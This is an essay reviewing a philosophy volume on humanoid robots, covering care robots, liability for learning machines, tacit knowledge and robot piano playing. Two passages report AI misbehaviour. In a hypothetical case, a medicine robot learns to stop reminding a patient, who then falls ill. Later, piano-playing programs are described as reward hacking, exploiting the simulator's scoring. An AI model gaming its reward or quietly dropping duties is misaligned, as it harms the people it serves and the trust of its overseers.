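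The study had only two people at each level, so its results are at most a first impression. Nobody played with a human partner for comparison, so the study doesn't support the suggestion on page 131 that musicians may prefer humanoids to people when looking for new forms of expression. The robot also did very little as a partner in the advanced trial, where the musician used the flute to select one of three notes, much like pressing a key on a keyboard.

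### Could a robot remind a patient to take medicine?

Decker mentions a robot that admonishes a patient about taking medicine (p. 107). The questions he collects from the five disciplines (pp. 94–99) have quite different answers for this robot.

Engineers can draw up a checklist of what a robot must do. A vacuuming robot succeeds if it cleans the floor quietly and reasonably quickly without damaging the furniture. A medicine robot would have to do more than remind the patient, since an alarm clock can do that. It would have to find the right patient in a flat it has never seen before, bring the right drug at the right time, and check whether the patient swallowed it. It would have to learn much of this on the spot, because people in need of care often cannot give it the necessary instructions.

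The economics of service robots are harder than those of factory robots. Robots need standard procedures, but services vary with the customer. Competitors can easily copy a new service and its inventor cannot patent it, so the developer may never recover the costs. Decker also asks whether the people who pay are the ones who benefit. If a family has to pay for the robot but the health insurer saves the cost of hospital stays, the family may decide against buying it even if society as a whole would gain. Decker calls such a mismatch a market failure that could justify government action.

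Lawyers have to ask who pays if the patient receives a double dose. Legislators also have to decide how strictly to regulate such robots before anyone knows how much harm they will do. Overly strict rules keep useful robots off the market, but faulty robots can ruin people's trust if the rules are too lax. Care robots also have to meet social law requirements that do not apply to a milking machine.

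The ethical argument for care robots starts from demography, because more people will need care and fewer will be there to provide it. Decker then asks whether a robot provides the same service, "keeping the meaning". A nurse who brings the tablets may also ask how the patient slept. If that is part of the service, a robot that delivers every tablet on time provides only part of it.

Psychologists study how people and robots divide the work, because the human carer may be left with only the tasks the robot cannot do. They also ask when a robot may correct someone without being told to. A nurse can insist, and a patient who refuses may face consequences, but Decker doubts whether patients would accept this from a machine. The robot's appearance may also matter. Grübler (p. 148) cites an experiment by Broadbent and colleagues in which people who pictured robots as human-shaped showed a rise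 in blood pressure when they met a medical robot.

Designers try to prevent this unease with familiar stereotypes, such as a childlike face that makes people want to look after the robot, or a feminine body that is supposed to make it less frightening. In another of the closing essays, Unger-Büttner (pp. 171–177) argues that these designs reinforce the stereotypes and that users simplify their language and behaviour to suit the machine. Unger-Büttner asks designers to examine these habits together with philosophers.

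Decker also takes up a safeguard from the 2001 expert report by Christaller and others. Wherever a robot has leeway to decide, its operators should inform the people affected and ask for their consent, and in medical treatment and care a refusal should count as a veto. Decker connects this with the principle that nobody may treat a person as a mere instrument. He adds that a veto costs money, presumably because a human carer has to take over. The veto protects patients who understand the choice much better than those with dementia, who may need the reminders most, and Decker does not say who should exercise it for them.

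### When a robot has learned to do harm

A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine might learn from the patient's reactions. If the patient dismisses the morning reminder every day, the robot may give it less and less often, until the patient misses an important dose and falls ill. The manufacturer did not program this change and could not have predicted it in detail, and the owner did not order it. Decker (p. 107) calls this the "responsibility gap", a term from a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. The 2001 report had already noted that it could be unclear whether a product's maker or its owner was liable, and recommended treating learning robots separately.

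On page 96, Decker mentions two possible solutions without choosing between them. The law could impose absolute liability, as it does for genetic engineering, or it could make the machine itself liable. Tachi's rule against anonymity would not help, because even if everyone knows who the operator is, the operator still gave no command.

Palatini's closing essay (pp. 163–169) gives a reason not to hold machines liable. It is about Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA and was alarmed when therapists wanted to use it on patients. Palatini follows Weizenbaum in treating responsibility as a social matter that people cannot pass on to technology, and quotes Irrgang's warning that if we judge computers as moral beings, the computer will become the guilty party.

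European law has since put more of the burden on manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. As before, injured people do not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault, but they must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

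A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The European Commission's 2022 proposal (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*) required courts to consider "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". The adopted directive kept this factor, according to the overview *eu product liability directive 101 chart*, and manufacturers remain liable for ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 in exceptional cases.

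The patient in the example could therefore argue that a medicine robot is defective if it can learn to stay silent. The manufacturer could not escape liability simply by pointing out that nobody had programmed the silence. The patient's argument would be weaker if the owner had deliberately trained the robot to keep quiet. If the robot was as safe as the public could expect, the directive provides no compensation, even though the patient was harmed.

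## Funk's case that robots cannot replace human knowing

When the medicine robot learns to stop reminding its patient, which nobody programmed it to do, lawyers ask who must pay for the consequences. A philosopher may also ask whether the robot knows anything. Funk argues in his chapter, "Humanoid Robots and Human Knowing" (pp. 69–87), that a robot does not gain human knowledge by having a human shape. Anyone who thought it did would have to believe that human knowledge consists entirely of propositions, statements that are true or false.

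### Six perspectives and five forms of knowledge

Funk uses Irrgang's term "perspectivity" for the standpoints from which people know and act (p. 69). He distinguishes six and names them after the grammatical persons.

| Person | Singular | Plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | I, who act | My own culture, with its language, gestures and values |
| Second | You, who respond to me | A foreign culture |
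| Third | An outside observer | What holds across cultures, such as natural laws and ethical arguments, and the legal and political bodies that apply it |

The scheme is not settled even between the two editors, since Irrgang puts institutions where Funk puts foreign cultures.

Funk then lists five forms of knowledge: bodily movement, perception, emotion, propositions and philosophical reflection. A pianist might use all five within a few seconds by striking a chord too hard, hearing it, wincing, naming the mistake and wondering whether a player has to obey the composer at all. For Funk, knowing is the process of combining these forms and the perspectives in a particular situation, usually with other people present. He complains that Descartes, who found certainty in his own thinking, left out the other person (p. 77).

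### A piano lesson

Funk's main example is Beethoven's *Moonlight Sonata* (pp. 74–75). The key signature has four sharps, which can mean E major or C-sharp minor, and the left hand's opening octave shows that it is C-sharp minor. Someone who works this out from the score knows a proposition about the sonata, and can know it without being able to play the piano.

Playing the piano begins with touch, as the player feels the weight and resistance of a key and adjusts the hand. A teacher sitting alongside shows a movement, the student copies it, and the teacher corrects it with another gesture, so neither has to speak. In Funk's terms, the student is the "I", the teacher is the "you", and the tradition of piano playing is the culture they share.

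The student acquires tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people show in a skill but cannot fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell", Polanyi wrote. The lesson clearly shows that such knowledge exists, but is weaker evidence that nobody could record it, because a camera and sensors under the keys would capture much that neither teacher nor student could describe.

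### From tacit knowledge to the limits of robots

Funk argues that robots cannot replace human knowing, though he does not list the steps of his argument (p. 70). Much human knowing is tacit, and people cannot turn all of it into propositions that an outside observer could state. A robot has only what somebody can state in that way, so it cannot have everything a human being knows.

Funk supports the part of his argument about robots with a passage from the German philosopher Peter Janich. To build a robot that could stand in for a person's creative action, an engineer would have to foresee incidents that are by definition unforeseeable. People cope with such incidents because they are in the situation, not viewing it from outside. Funk applies this to engineers too, citing Hans Poser's remark that to solve a technical problem, an engineer has to understand the given situation as a unique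 one (pp. 75–76).

Janich's contradiction applies to an engineer who tries to store a response to every possible incident, but not to one who builds a machine that works out a response when the incident occurs. Parents cannot foresee what their children will meet either, yet they raise children who manage. Irrgang's chapter contains a counterexample (p. 35). When Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to the computer Deep Blue, its play seemed to him intuitive and inventive. He concluded that quantity turns into quality at some point, at least in chess. The programmers had not foreseen those moves but had written a procedure for finding them.

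Zimmerli says the answer to whether machines can set their own aims "has to be" no if people want to keep the notion of a human being (p. 19). Engineers therefore could not refute him with a demonstration, though he concedes that a yes would call for new deliberations. Funk instead gives a reason based on how people know things, which evidence about what robots can learn could weaken.

### Action without a subject

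Funk allows that robots "act" in one sense (p. 76), since an outside observer can ascribe actions to a machine. Irrgang's example is a robot instructed to collect items on Mars (p. 41). An observer could describe its goal and its course of action, but for Irrgang nobody is doing the collecting. He describes this as action without an acting subject, and thinks robots will remain instruments however much they behave like animals (p. 33).

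Funk says a robot could therefore sit at a piano and simulate the sonata but could not interpret the score with a personal articulation (p. 77). It has no first-person standpoint from which to relate to a listener's or a teacher's response. He quotes Irrgang's distinction between a robot, which behaves within a "frame", and a human, who acts within a "horizon", a cultural background that the person can never survey completely (p. 78).

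### The robot as a "quasi-other"

Funk denies that robots have a perspective of their own, but he thinks they will change human perspectives. Unlike a hand axe, a service robot may answer its user. People then address it as "you", and it becomes what Don Ihde and Coeckelbergh call a "quasi-other", something people treat somewhat like another person. Funk compares it to a mirror (pp. 70–71). People adjust their speech, gestures and perhaps feelings to the robot's responses, as they do with one another. A robot with no social life of its own can therefore still affect how its users relate to other people.

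Funk also places robots in a long history in which tools and bodies changed together (p. 79). Early livestock breeders, for example, changed their own genes, and their cultures developed the ability to digest lactose. Funk hypothesizes that dealing with robots continues such traditions. He gives no evidence that robots have any biological effect, and the lactose change took many generations.

Funk applies the same scheme to Germany and Japan (pp. 81–83). The physics and mathematics of robots are the same everywhere, and journals and conferences spread engineering expertise internationally, but how people handle a robot depends on their culture. A country that imports a technology has to adapt it to local values and tacit skills, which is why Funk speaks of many modernities rather than one. Christians learned to see the human being as the image of God and a robot, like a stone, as soulless,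 while Shinto animism lets a Japanese user treat a robot as having a soul. This may look irrational scientifically, but Funk says such a user takes it for granted.

This claim is about what makes sense to someone, and Funk can make it without believing that robots have souls. It is less clear how many Japanese users it describes. Funk quotes Toyoaki Nishida, who suspects that Japanese enthusiasm owes more to a shortage of young workers than to religion, and the surveys don't support the stereotype either.

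The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If treating a robot as someone is reasonable from one cultural standpoint, Funk needs to say from which standpoint he knows that nobody is there. An outside observer cannot tell whether anyone is there, because on Funk's own account actions and events look alike from outside.

### Robots that learn without stated rules

Zimmerli's chapter already describes a machine that acquires a movement nobody has put into words (pp. 21–22). A worker guides a laser-welding arm through the motion a few times by hand, and the arm then repeats it unaided. Zimmerli calls this teaching rather than programming, though he denies that the arm is autonomous in the philosophical sense. Irrgang also expects that robots may learn patterns of behaviour, but insists that no algorithm can simulate implicit knowledge (p. 41).

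Robot hands have since learned to play Funk's own instrument, the piano. In reinforcement learning, a program tries movements and receives a numerical reward for good results, so it gradually settles on movements that work. According to *Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization* (2026), the RoboPianist project used this method to teach a pair of simulated hands to play complex pieces. A later dataset, RP1M, contains on the order of a million robot piano motions, automatically labeled to show which finger goes where, that other programs can learn to imitate. *HandelBot* (2026) gets a robot to play a real piano by quickly adapting what it has already learned.

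People still supply the score and the formula for the reward, but they don't describe how to move the fingers, which Funk's student learns by gesture.

The results also partly support Funk. Even as their accuracy improves, the programs remain prone to "reward hacking", in which they exploit the simulator's scoring and move the hands unnaturally. A teacher sitting beside a pupil would notice such movements at once. But *Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization* treats posture as one more thing to train, so this flaw is a poor basis for claiming a permanent difference between robots and humans.

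Driving is a harder case for the argument because it happens among other people. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, on whom Funk draws, said that computers could never drive cars because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. In *Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls this prediction and a similar one by Harry Collins, who thought that driving through traffic to a destination requires knowledge that belongs to a society and cannot be reduced to an algorithm.

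Both were wrong about the cars, since driverless taxis now take passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. Janich's worry still has some basis, though, because unusual situations such as roadworks can cause these cars trouble.

Whether such machines defeat Funk's step about robots depends on what "propositional" means. If it means what a person could state as rules, the step is false, because no engineer could state what a trained robot hand does. Funk could instead count any numbers in a computer as propositional. The step would then be true of every digital robot, but Funk would lose the support for his claim that tacit knowledge cannot be put in this form. Polanyi said that people cannot tell all they know, but he did not show that no set of numbers could produce the same skill. Funk's argument therefore works only if "propositional" has the first meaning for people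 and the second for robots.

Funk's own test of tacit knowledge further weakens his case. In a footnote (pp. 73–74) he writes that the criterion of truth for embodied knowing is practical success or failure, not logical evidence. By this test, a student who can play the sonata has the knowledge, even if the student cannot explain it. If the same test applies to robots, a robot that plays the right notes would have at least some of the student's knowledge.

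The same footnote points to Funk's reply, which opens with Armin Grunwald's remark that knowledge of means and ends, and of how to correct faults, belongs to action and not to behaviour. A robot hand that strikes the right keys is behaving, not acting. It has no goals, so the success belongs to the researchers, who wanted to hear the piece.

The reply is coherent, but it makes the whole case depend on the missing subject instead of tacit knowledge. A program that prints the key of the *Moonlight Sonata* has no subject either, so it does not even know what key the piece is in. Irrgang accepts something like this when he says that a calculator is not conscious of its arithmetic (p. 41). The difference between people and robots is then no longer a special kind of knowledge that machines cannot acquire.

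The claim that robots "cannot replace" human knowing also becomes weaker. Decker asks whether a robot can replace the service a person provides in a given task, and a passenger who wants to cross town needs only the right behaviour from the car. But a piano student may want a person's judgement and company as well as correct fingering, so the lack of a knowing subject could matter a great deal.

### From Mozart to the robot

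In "Mozart to Robot" (pp. 135–143), Funk and the musicologist Jörg Jewanski discuss two composers who wrote for mechanical instruments and so had to decide what a machine could take over from a player. Mozart wrote for the musical clock, in which clockwork turns a barrel that makes small pipes sound. He did it for money, and in October 1790 he told his wife in a letter that he detested the work and that the pipes sounded too high and childish. He was writing funeral music for a count who planned to display a dead field marshal in a glass coffin. At Mozart's urging, a larger instrument replaced the small one.

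Conlon Nancarrow, an American who moved to Mexico City in 1940, gladly chose the machine. He wrote about fifty studies for the player piano, which plays notes from a paper roll. A virtuoso can play about 15 notes a second in a scale, while a player piano can play up to 100. It can also play more notes at once, and notes further apart, than any hand can. One study is a canon in twelve voices. In another, one voice speeds up while the other slows down.

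Limits can be as fruitful as new capabilities. In the first movement of Beethoven's piano sonata op. 31 no. 2, the upper part rises in octaves in bars 59 to 62. Beethoven's keyboard was too short for the same rise when the passage returns in bars 189 to 192, so he stayed in the same register and built the intensity through harmony. Funk and Jewanski find the result even stronger (pp. 140–141).

In the piano lesson, a body learned from an instrument and a teacher. These cases show that the instrument also helps determine what there is to learn, and that composers bring habits from old instruments to new ones. Nancarrow, for example, began by writing for human players. Funk and Jewanski expect music robots to join the keyboard and the CD player as classroom tools, and perhaps to lead to new styles, but they expect the creativity to remain with people. They insist several times that robots will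 not replace musicians.

Nancarrow's career does not fully support that. He turned to the player piano partly because performers did not work out his music adequately, so for these pieces the machine did replace the pianist. The composer was still needed, which fits the claim about creativity but not the claim about musicians in general. A player piano also repeats a fixed roll, so it provides little evidence about a robot that can learn and respond.

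### Tacit knowledge in Funk's later work

Funk kept the theme when he moved to Vienna. The University of Vienna's *Talks* lists an "academic guitar-performance" in 2016 on technology, music and cognitive science. That year he proposed in *Tacit Security?* that a security policy based on tacit knowledge could help protect data in social robotics. His work also turned more directly to ethics. The university's *Publications* includes a 2020 paper on whether robot ethics can be standardised and a 2022 textbook on the ethics of robots and AI.

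Funk revises his case most clearly in *Nichtwissen ist Macht!* ("Not knowing is power!"), a German essay written after the 2023 translation of Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge*. He admits that the old argument about bodily skills seems obsolete in an age of machine learning and social robots (pp. 46–47), but maintains that the difference between humans and machines is still one of kind, not degree. In his view, "learning" is a metaphor when people apply it to machines (p. 42), and a chatbot, like a radio, is a medium through which people speak to people. He considers that training data might subject a machine to a tradition, much as an apprentice submits to one, but says the result is information, not personal knowledge (p. 50).

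Funk repeats in the essay that practical success makes this kind of knowledge true (p. 54), so the difficulty from 2014 remains. In the earlier chapter, he said that philosophical reflection was the form of knowledge robots were least able to replace (p. 83), but he now says that the formal parts of ethics, which deal with arguments about moral language and universal principles, are especially easy for machine learning to replace (p. 54). He defends the art of living well and the movement back and forth between that art and the theory.

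He also considers tacit knowledge part of the "critical infrastructure" of a democracy. Unlike a constitution, which can be passed on in writing, the skill of living with free speech and disagreement passes from person to person and may take generations to develop. Schools would weaken it by training children in what computers do best.

Funk spoke about this at the Robophilosophy conference in August 2024, and the paper appeared in the proceedings as *What is the Role of Personal Knowledge in Social Robotics and its Ethics?* (2025). The talk's abstract, on Aarhus University's *Methodology* page, suggests that shared human knowing may be even more vulnerable than human bodies. This worry applies even if robots can acquire skills. If robots played the piano so well that people stopped taking lessons, the knowledge that passes between teacher and student would still disappear.
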